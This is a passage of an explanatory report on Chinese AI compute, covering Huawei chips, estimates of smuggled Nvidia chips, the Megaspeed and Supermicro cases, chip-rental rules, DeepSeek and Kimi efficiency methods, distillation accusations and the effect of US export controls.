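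That software is one of Huawei's weak points. The leading laboratories have spent years testing CUDA, the Nvidia programming tools that most AI developers use. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the Chinese alternatives as full of bugs, poorly documented and unstable. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, and Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

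Other developers report more success. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. The number of chips is believable, because even if all were 910Cs, the cluster would have about 38,000 H100-equivalents, less than half as many as Horinger. But the model's size doesn't show how good it is, or how much time the company lost to failures and slow software.

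Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* also reports that Chinese chips are beginning to power training runs. Wider use should help Huawei fix its software, because developers who run demanding work on the chips will find faults in it. But Epoch finds that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

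## How restricted chips still reach Chinese users

Chinese laboratories have had three ways to use restricted Nvidia chips. Smugglers bring chips into China through other countries. Data centres outside China rent computing time to Chinese customers, which was generally legal until November 2026. The US government also licenses some sales, reportedly including some to a company whose office looked empty. Analysts have studied smuggling most closely, but the newest estimate of how many chips were smuggled by the end of 2025 ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

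### Estimates of smuggling

Smugglers had little reason to operate on a large scale before October 2023, because Chinese companies could still legally buy the H800. Gregory Allen, a technology analyst, told a House committee in 2025 that he knew of no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before that date. Industry sources had told him that large H100 smuggling operations were running by early 2024.

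The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of about 140,000. At the central estimate, smuggled chips made up about 10 per cent of the computing power China acquired that year for training AI, though the share could have been anywhere from 1 to 40 per cent.

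CNAS estimated these numbers with a model rather than by adding up confirmed cases. The model covered small orders through resellers and large orders through front companies that pose as cloud providers. For each unknown, such as the number of front companies, CNAS chose a range of plausible values, then drew values at random many times and calculated the total each time. The totals vary widely because small uncertainties in each number multiply. For example, ten front companies that each buy 10,000 chips and send half of them to China would supply 50,000, but doubling both the number of companies and the chips each one buys would raise the total to 200,000.

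Some of the inputs came from investigations by six news outlets. The researchers also found 132 online listings for restricted chips in China, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. They called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can advertise chips they don't have, and several sellers can advertise the same ones.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extended the work to the end of 2025 and estimated the total in two ways. The first starts from indictments and press reports of missing chips, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gives a central estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the amount each sells, which gives 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000.

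The two calculations support each other less than they seem to, because they share some cases and the second uses parts of the CNAS model. The table shows Epoch's comparison with earlier estimates, in numbers of chips, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |

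ChinaTalk built its 2025 figure on the CNAS one, so an error in the first would carry over to the second.

By Epoch's central estimates, the number of smuggled chips rose by about two thirds between 2024 and 2025, but their total computing power tripled, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer B200s and B300s, which even the relaxed rules of 2026 bar from export to China.

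### Court cases and the largest allegations

In November 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department said that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, involving chips worth billions of dollars. The charges alone do not prove smuggling, and the evidence shows much more in some cases than in others.

The largest case involves employees of Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors accuse them of sending servers worth $2.5 billion to a company that passed them on to China. Epoch AI notes that the indictment specifically accounts for only $510 million worth reaching China, in April and May 2025, but also says that most of the servers went there. Epoch therefore assumed that servers worth between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion reached China. The evidence is firmer in a much smaller case, Hao Global, where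 a plea deal indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China.

The other very large allegation concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Between 2023 and November 2025 it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, but Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 or so have roughly the computing power of 111,000 H100s. Some may have been in storage or at a site Nvidia had not visited, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none went to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

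Megaspeed also looked like an unusual customer from the start. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, reports that a new Singapore company took ownership of it in November 2023, three weeks after Washington tightened its rules on Chinese-owned buyers abroad. Four days later, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud partner. Megaspeed had no customers then and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, yet it later bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. These facts should have prompted questions, but they don't prove that Nvidia knew of any smuggling.

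According to the Department of Justice, Commerce opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected it. Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving Nvidia chips from other companies afterwards. McGuire suggests one supplier may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur. US rules allow sales to Chinese-owned firms inside the United States, so chip sellers could supply Aivres without a licence.

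Accounts differ on why Commerce then stopped its Megaspeed inquiry. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the inquiry stalled after the lawyer intervened. *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributes the pause to prosecutors, which fits the official statement that the Justice Department took over the criminal case. Both accounts could be true, since the order of events doesn't show what caused the pause. As of 11 November 2026, neither Nvidia nor Megaspeed was reported to be facing charges.

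### What Huang said in 2025 and in 2026

In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

Huang denied misleading anyone, saying, "I made statements that were truthful" (quoted in Bell, 2026, *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*). He maintained that Nvidia follows the export rules but can't control its chips once they move through what he called a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

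The dates make Huang's earlier statement that there was "no evidence" hard to defend. MPR News' *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he learned in 2024 of the government's investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips. The Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records in the same month he made the statement. An investigation doesn't prove diversion, and Huang may have meant that nobody had shown him proof. But several news outlets had by then published interviews with smugglers, so saying there was no evidence was a much stronger claim than saying there was no proof.

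Huang also testified that Nvidia learned at some point that Megaspeed didn't want it to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres. The timing matters a great deal, but the hearing didn't establish when Nvidia learned this. A Republican senator has demanded the letters Commerce sent to Nvidia. Gioino (2026) notes in *'Troubling and potentially telling'* that they would show what officials had told the company.

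Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying repeatedly to justify his sales to China, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Senators also asked about his undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. In a private interview with House members two days earlier, he said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, by the committees' count reported in PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026).

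Attorney General Todd Blanche has said there is no evidence of a crime by Nvidia or Huang. He repeated this in an interview reported on 6 December in Stanciuc's *Blanche says DOJ probes Nvidia ‘because of who they are’, not crimes* (2026). His statement carries less weight than it would after a full inquiry, because the Justice Department had not formally investigated Huang before Blanche first cleared him in November, according to a Reuters report cited in Raw Story's *Todd Blanche cleared Nvidia CEO without ever opening formal probe into him* (2026).

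Congress is continuing its own inquiry. The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). McGuire thinks the most important question is how many chips went to China or to Chinese shell companies. Huang confirmed in his testimony that smuggling happens but gave no number, so his testimony doesn't help show whether the high or low estimates are more accurate.

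### Renting chips in other countries

For years, US export controls mostly governed where chips could go rather than who could use them over the internet. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary needed a licence to buy an H100, but it could rent the same chip from a Malaysian data centre without one. Epoch AI notes that rentals were still restricted for certain uses and for blacklisted customers. It leaves rented chips out of its smuggling estimate because they never enter China.

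There is less evidence on how much computing capacity Chinese developers rent than on smuggling, but the company Megaspeed gives some idea of the scale. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia* reports that Megaspeed filled data centres across Southeast Asia with Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies. According to McGuire, Alibaba was its anchor customer.

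If the 86,000 chips that Nvidia catalogued there were all H100s, they would have slightly more capacity than Huawei's data centre in Horinger, one of the largest in China. If they included as many newer chips as the missing 50,000, they would have the capacity of about 190,000 H100s. Some of that capacity may not have gone to Chinese customers, but Megaspeed was only one of the companies in this business.

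The rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the seller knows it will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at a total processing performance of 12 million. An H100 scores 15,832, so the limit is

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s.

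That is far too few to train a leading model. BIS counts linked data centres as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting chips between them. The rule also covers chips that an operator bought for other customers and later switches to Chinese customers.

Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat should worry a company that already has all the hardware it wants less than one that needs Nvidia's next chips. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about the legality of some earlier rentals contestable. In early December the rule was too new to have shown much effect.

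The rule also exposed a dispute within the administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which normally drafts such rules, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written this one. According to TechSpot, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that his department and others pushed for action on Megaspeed for months while Commerce obstructed it.

Nvidia had set its own limit shortly before. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reports that Nvidia told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China. If every chip earned the same, a provider with 10,000 H100s could rent about 4,900 of them to Chinese customers and still comply, which is more than six times the number the BIS threshold allows.

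### A licence for a company with an empty-looking office

Washington's licensing of the H200 depends on officials knowing who the buyer is. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) says The New York Times found that the Commerce Department had approved sales to New Matrix, a company whose office near Beijing appeared vacant. Chinese company records also linked New Matrix's owners to Wise Road Capital, an investment fund the department had blacklisted in 2024 for allegedly helping Beijing acquire sensitive chip companies.

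An empty office could simply reflect a recent move. The link to Wise Road is more serious, because officials could have checked the owners against their own blacklist. Because the BIS rule on majority-owned subsidiaries was suspended, careful licence review was the main protection against a blacklisted owner buying through another company.

One bad approval doesn't show how often such mistakes happen. New Matrix may not have received any chips, because Beijing was blocking most deliveries at the time. Poorly checked buyers could account for only part of the licensed H200s that reached the mainland.

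### The three routes beside Huawei's output

The table compares the available figures with Huawei's production, in H100-equivalents. Huawei's 2025 figure is an upper limit because it assumes all 800,000 chips were 910Cs, the best Huawei made that year.

| Source of computing power | Period | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | 2025 | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.29 million) |
| Huawei's production | 2025 | Up to 610,000 |
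| Rented chips: Megaspeed's catalogued servers only | November 2025 | 86,000 to 190,000 |
| Licensed H200s on the mainland | 2026 | Up to about 100,000 |
| Huawei's expected production | 2026 | 880,000 |

On the central estimate, smugglers supplied about four fifths as much computing power in 2025 as Huawei did. The true figure could be less than a third or more than double. Smuggled chips were probably also more useful for training than Huawei chips with the same rated computing power, because Nvidia's software works better.

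Rental is harder to compare with smuggling because Megaspeed's servers are one company's stock rather than a year's supply, and a Chinese customer loses access when the contract ends. But rented chips can run in large, well-equipped data centres, while smuggled ones may arrive in small batches that are harder to combine. If other providers rented out similar amounts, legal rental could have rivalled smuggling.

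### What known cases can't reveal

To estimate all smuggling from the cases that have come to light, an analyst has to guess how much remains hidden:

total = amount that reached China in known cases / share of smuggling that investigators find

The allegations Epoch AI collected add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. If three quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all the chips in the smaller cases reached China, and the reports are 80 per cent accurate (Epoch's central assumption), the total that got there is about 150,000 H100-equivalents. The table shows what this would mean at the detection rates Epoch considers.

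| Share of smuggling found | Total in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 80 per cent | About 190,000 |
| 25 per cent | 600,000 |
| 10 per cent | 1.5 million |

Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips. Epoch based its central estimate of 25 per cent partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, where investigators who catch one offence can often uncover earlier ones. Chip smuggling may be easier or harder to find than either.

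The known cases may also differ from the hidden ones. Supermicro and Megaspeed make up almost nine tenths of the alleged total, so one undiscovered scheme as large as either would add 40 to 50 per cent to it. Journalists can find dealers who advertise, but a company that arranges its own supply has no reason to advertise. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers there are easier to interview than the people who get the chips out of other countries.

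A rise in prosecutions can't show whether smuggling is growing, because it could also mean that the government is looking harder. The Department of Justice says penalties in export cases are 18 times as high as under President Biden, but that figure covers all goods, not only chips. Investigators have had little money. CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million from three reported cases, compared with about $55 million a year for BIS enforcement. That budget had fallen in real terms even as BIS took on new controls against Russia and China. In 2025 the whole agency had $191 million, less than a tenth of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case.

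## How Chinese developers do more with less compute

Even with smuggled and rented chips, Chinese developers have far less compute than their American rivals, yet their best models trail by only about six months. Some analysts attribute this to efficient design, while US officials stress distillation from American models. A developer can do both, and one that follows others also does not have to repeat their experiments.

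### Running only part of the network

An ordinary "dense" language model uses every weight to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its weights into smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 256 experts in most of its layers. For each token, a router scores all 256, runs the eight with the highest scores and combines their outputs. One more expert runs for every token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for any one token.

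A common rule of thumb for the number of operations needed in pretraining is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active weights and D is the number of training tokens. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Running all 671 billion weights would have taken 18 times as many. That exaggerates the saving, because a dense model of that size would probably be better than V3.

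A fairer comparison is between V3 and a dense model that somebody has trained. Willison notes that Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights and about 15 trillion training tokens, took 30.8 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). V3 took 2.8 million, or one eleventh. The formula gives the same ratio for the amount of calculation, so DeepSeek's chips did about as much calculation per hour as Meta's, and nearly all the saving came from using fewer weights per token.

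The design still requires all the weights to be held in memory, and because the experts are spread over many chips, data has to travel between chips. The slower connections of DeepSeek's H800s made this harder. DeepSeek wrote software that moves data while the chips are calculating. DeepSeek also slightly lowers the score of any overloaded expert, so that other chips don't sit idle waiting for it.

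### Compressed and sparse attention

Attention is the part of a model that relates each token to the ones before it. The model keeps a record of every earlier token in the key-value cache. With full attention, it compares each new token with the whole cache, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the total work.

V3 shrinks each record before storing it. DeepSeek V4, from April 2026, also merges records, alternating between two kinds of layer. The table shows what happens when V4 Pro adds a token to a text of a million tokens.

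| Kind of layer | Entries stored | Entries read |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention, for comparison | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Merges every 4 tokens, reads the most relevant | 250,000 | 1,024 |
| Merges every 128 tokens, reads everything | About 7,800 | About 7,800 |

Both kinds of V4 layer also read the last 128 tokens uncompressed, since recent words usually matter most.

The overall saving is smaller than the table suggests. The model has to score all 250,000 entries to find the 1,024 most relevant, though it does this with 4-bit arithmetic, which takes little compute. The experts also have to run however short the text is. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, for a million-token text, V4 Pro needs 27 per cent as much calculation per token as the earlier V3.2 and 10 per cent as much cache. V3.2 was already efficient, and V4's cache is only about 2 per cent as large as that of a common attention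 design. The savings are much smaller for short texts.

Moonshot took a different approach with Kimi K3. Three of every four attention layers use Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a fixed-size table instead of a growing list. For each new token, the layer looks up what the table already holds, computes how the new information differs and adds only the difference. Older information gradually fades.

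Others have found the method useful. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that, in tests on models with 5 to 15 billion weights, replacing a similar method with Moonshot's raised mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points. There is less evidence that it works on very long texts. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that Moonshot supports its million-token claim with benchmark scores, not measurements of how the attention layers behave at that length.

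### Arithmetic with shorter numbers

Chips such as the H800 calculate twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and 8-bit numbers take half the memory. But they are less precise, and rounding errors can build up until a training run fails. DeepSeek did most of V3's heavy calculation in 8 bits and kept the more sensitive steps at higher precision. It says it was the first to show that this works for such a large model.

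V4 stores each of its experts' weights in four bits. 1.6 trillion weights would fill 3.2 terabytes at 16 bits each, but only 0.8 terabytes at four bits. On current chips this saves memory but doesn't raise peak speed, because the experts still multiply the 4-bit weights by 8-bit numbers.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek calculated V3's training cost by multiplying GPU-hours by an assumed rental price:

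2.788 million hours × $2 = $5.576 million

Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours, on 2,048 H800s running for just under two months. Training the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 hours, and post-training took 5,000.

The figure leaves out earlier research and test runs, as DeepSeek said in the same report. It also leaves out salaries, data and the cost of the R1-series model whose reasoning V3 was trained to imitate in post-training. SemiAnalysis, a chip research company, was confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware over its history. DeepSeek used that hardware for many projects, so the total isn't the cost of V3 either.

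A rough estimate for V3 lies between the two. Denain and Wu found that final training runs made up between 9.6 and 22.6 per cent of research compute spending at three other developers. If DeepSeek's share was in that range, V3's $5.6 million final run implies total research compute spending of about $25 million to $58 million. The $5.6 million is not comparable with an American company's whole research budget, because it covers one training run and the budget covers years of work.

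### DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3

Chinese developers have disclosed less about the cost of their 2026 models. DeepSeek left specific economic details out of its V4 release, Techzine noted. According to Tencent Tech's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, Moonshot did not disclose the number or type of chips used in K3's main pretraining run, how many hours they ran or the number of training tokens. The table applies the rule of thumb where the numbers are available. The K2 figures come from *Kimi K2* (2025).

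| Model | Total weights (billions) | Active weights (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 37 | 14.8 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | 1,000 | 32 | 15.5 | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,600 | 49 | 33 | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,780 | 104 | Not disclosed | – |

V4 Pro's pretraining took about three times as much compute as V3's. At the same price and speed per chip, it would have cost about $16 million. If Moonshot trained K3 on as many tokens as DeepSeek used for V4, K3 would have cost about twice that.

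Moonshot claims in its technical report on K3 (2026) that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of a given amount of compute as K2 did. This compares two Moonshot models, so it doesn't show that K3 is more efficient than an American one. K3's hardware is in dispute. Tencent Tech assumed that Moonshot had several thousand chips of the H100's generation or their equivalent. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that it had access to Nvidia's GB300s, which the export rules bar from China. If he is right, good chips explain more of K3's performance, and efficient design less, than its admirers think.

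These are still small runs by American standards. Luong lists an estimate of 5 × 10^26 operations for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. That is about 50 times as many as V4's pretraining used, although the Grok figure probably includes reinforcement learning and the V4 figure doesn't. Grok 4 came out a month before GPT-5, which CAISI found about as capable as V4.

### American developers use the same methods

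Mixture-of-experts models originated outside China. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces their use in this kind of network to GShard, a Google translation system from 2020, and to the French company Mistral. Luong describes the design as standard for leading models in both countries, though DeepSeek helped to popularise very large open ones. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, an American open model, also combines experts with an alternative to full attention that needs less compute. DeepSeek took two of V4's techniques from work OpenAI had published.

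Efficiency can explain why Chinese developers stay so close with less compute only if their methods are better than American ones. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research company Futurum, told Fortune that Chinese laboratories cut the computation needed for attention roughly tenfold, while American ones at first "just" used more compute (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). The leading American companies publish little about their current designs, so outsiders can't check whether Chinese methods are still more efficient.

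### What counts as improper distillation

Distillation is a normal way to build models, and developers often distil their own. To make V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them all. Developers may also distil another company's open-weight model if its licence allows this.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their closed models under terms that forbid customers from using the answers to build competing models. A developer that does so breaks a contract, which is not automatically a crime, but American officials describe large-scale distillation as theft.

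The accusations go back to 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people they linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service, according to Just Security. In February 2026 OpenAI complained about DeepSeek to a House committee. The same month, Anthropic said three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

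On 8 September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made the broadest accusation so far, in advisory AA26-251A. They said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew. They called distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy. They also said DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure was misleading because it left out the true cost of the distilled data.

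China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and credited the country's progress to its own science and technology. After officials made similar claims earlier in the year, the Chinese embassy in Washington said Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property, TechRadar reported.

Some of the advisory's dates are inconsistent. According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled 12 American models to train V3 and R1 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of those models existed. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September 2025, after the stated period. DeepSeek kept releasing updated versions of V3 and R1 during 2025, so the agencies may mean those. In that case, most of the listed models are irrelevant to the original V3, whose training cost the agencies were criticising.

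### How much distillation can transfer

A few billion tokens are a tiny share of pretraining data. Ten billion would be 0.03 per cent of what DeepSeek used for V4. The same amount could matter a great deal in post-training, which uses fewer examples, each with more effect. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on about 1.5 million examples, and Anthropic attributed nearly nine times that many exchanges to MiniMax. The 150,000 exchanges it attributed to DeepSeek would make up only a tenth of such a set, though DeepSeek may also have used other companies' models.

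The best public experiment on training a small model with a larger model's answers comes from DeepSeek's R1 paper. DeepSeek took a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and trained it on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. The resulting model scored 72.6 per cent on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1 itself. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model by trial and error (reinforcement learning), without R1's examples, it scored 47 per cent. Training on R1's examples therefore gave the small model most of R1's ability on this test, with far less compute than reinforcement learning.

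The mathematics shows why. When DeepSeek merged V4's specialists, it trained the new model to reduce

Σ p_student × log(p_student / p_teacher)

a sum over possible next tokens, where each p is the probability a model gives to a token. The sum is zero when the two models agree completely and positive otherwise, so an answer better than the teacher's earns nothing extra. A company distilling a rival's closed model is usually worse off, because it sees only the words the teacher chose and not the full set of probabilities.

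A company that distills other models can still build one that is better than any single source. It can learn coding from one model and mathematics from another, discard the wrong answers, and then use reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check. Reinforcement learning also requires chips and skill. A company that only copied would always have to wait for the leader's next release.

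Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. The US agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train it. Fable 5 came out 37 days before K3, so its answers could have shaped the final stages of training but hardly the pretraining of a model with 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot had published one part of K3's design, Kimi Delta Attention, in October 2025, and DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026) links other parts to a talk Yang Zhilin gave in March 2026.

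The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's uneven abilities are a sign of distillation. K3 does well at programming and office work but poorly at attacking software. Anthropic's safeguards block Claude from answering advanced questions about such attacks, so a model trained on Claude's answers would learn little about them. But Moonshot may not have trained K3 for hacking. A month later, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, which suggests that a Chinese developer can acquire this skill even when American companies try to block it.

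### Why following costs less

A developer that follows the leader saves money even if it never copies the answers of the leader's model. Suppose ten ideas each cost $5 million to test and only one works. The leader spends $50 million to find it, while a follower that hears which one worked can reproduce it for $5 million. Sometimes the leader's product is enough to reveal what worked. OpenAI's o1-preview showed in September 2024 that training a model to reason at length worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later.

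Chinese developers give the same help to others. While training V4, DeepSeek ran into sudden jumps in the model's error. It found and published two remedies, although it admitted it didn't fully understand why they worked. Tencent Tech argues that K3's technical report gives other developers a reusable recipe for models of its size. American companies can read these reports too, so publishing them helps American companies keep their lead as well as helping Chinese rivals catch up.

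This advantage shrinks as a follower gets closer to the leader, because fewer proven ideas are left to borrow. It also depends on what the leader reveals, and American companies now reveal much less than they did in 2020.

### Cheap models abroad

Chinese models have spread widely because they are cheap and their weights can be downloaded. By March 2026, developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on the sharing site Hugging Face, according to Luong. Ameya Kanitkar, co-founder of the measurement company Larridin, told Fortune that in the businesses Larridin tracks, models such as GLM-5.2 handle about 75 per cent of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of American models. American models kept their advantage on the most complex work.

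The cheaper Chinese models get far more use than the strongest one, K3. OpenCode's *Compare AI models* counted 1.3 million users of DeepSeek V4 Pro and 592,000 users of K3 in one coding tool between late July and mid-September 2026. V4 Pro processed 16 times as many tokens as K3. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (Max)とKimi K3 (Max)* puts the cost per task at $0.67 for V4 Pro and $2.00 for K3, though K3 scored 44 on Artificial Analysis' index and V4 Pro scored 36.

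A model with free weights still costs money to run. K3's weights would fill about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per weight and 1.4 terabytes at four, far more than an ordinary computer can hold. Martindale (2026) also notes in *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry* that the model needs powerful hardware. Most users therefore reach such models through a cloud company.

Foreign use can help the developer. Outside engineers improve the software that runs the model, and *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reported a hundredfold improvement in V4's performance within 26 days. Researchers who adapt an open model may also publish methods that the developer can use in its next one. Luong describes this as a loop in which adoption leads to improvement and then to more adoption.

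The loop is weaker when another company hosts the model. If an American cloud company runs K3 on its own servers, it normally holds the users' conversations, so Moonshot can't train on them. Moonshot also earns nothing from those users unless the host agrees to pay. Download counts therefore overstate what Chinese developers gain from foreign use, and nobody has measured how much of the improvement in their models comes from that use.

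## Whether the controls slowed Chinese AI

US chip controls have probably slowed Chinese AI, but nobody knows by how much. They have clearly held back Chinese production of advanced chips and probably limited how many people Chinese companies can serve. It is much harder to tell whether the best Chinese models would be better without the controls.

### Why the size of the gap doesn't settle the question

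The effect of the controls is the difference between two lags, and only one of them can be measured:

effect = lag with the controls − lag without them

Whether the controls slowed Chinese AI depends on how far Chinese models would have trailed without them. For example, if Chinese models trail by six months but would otherwise have trailed by two, the controls added four months to the gap. If they would otherwise have trailed by eight, the controls helped China narrow the gap by two months.

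The gap between US and Chinese AI narrowed during three years of tightening chip controls, which is why Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, calls the controls a cautionary tale. But the gap might have narrowed faster without them. A wide gap wouldn't prove that the controls worked, either. The longest lag Epoch AI has recorded was the 14 months to May 2024, and Chinese companies could still legally buy the H800 chip for about half of that time, so the controls explain at most part of the lag.

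Laboratories can also lack chips because they have too little money. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan attributed the lack of compute at Chinese laboratories, particularly start-ups, to both export controls and limited capital.

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says opinion about the controls swings because there is no agreed measure of their success. It proposes using compute as the measure, and estimates that China would have 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025, compared with 14.3 million in the United States. Chips are easier to count than lost progress, but by that measure the controls could succeed without affecting Chinese models.

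### What Chinese executives say

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in July 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Gregory Allen quotes him in an early 2025 CSIS paper, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Liang has a reason to complain, since he would benefit if Washington relaxed the rules. But supporters of the controls use such complaints as evidence that the controls work. Feith, for example, cites leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek to show that Americans are not the only ones who see a shortage.

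Liang's company was also better off than most. Its parent, High-Flyer, had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, and only four other Chinese companies had that many. A start-up with less money might have given a different answer.

Tencent's executives have repeatedly complained about a lack of compute. Wang Qi, a vice-president of its cloud business, said in May 2025 that tighter controls would "widen the gap" with the United States in AI adoption in the short term. In August 2026 Tang Daosheng, who runs that business, wrote in a company magazine that a severe shortage of compute had slowed model training and product development, according to Yicai's *腾讯高管回应“腾讯做AI慢了”质疑* (2026). Tang was answering critics who said Tencent had been slow in AI, so he had an incentive to blame the shortage.

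The most specific statement came from Martin Lau, Tencent's president. On 18 November 2026, two days after Washington announced its rule on rented chips, he said the next version of the company's Hunyuan model might take longer to develop. "It sets everyone back in China," he added (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from over*). He said the limits affected both rented chips and Tencent's own data centres, according to the Chinese technology site TMTPost (2026, *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型*).

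Lau's statement is more credible than a general complaint because he was giving investors bad news. But the rule may not explain the whole delay. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* (2026) reports that Tencent wants its next model to be much larger, and a larger model usually takes longer to train on the same chips.

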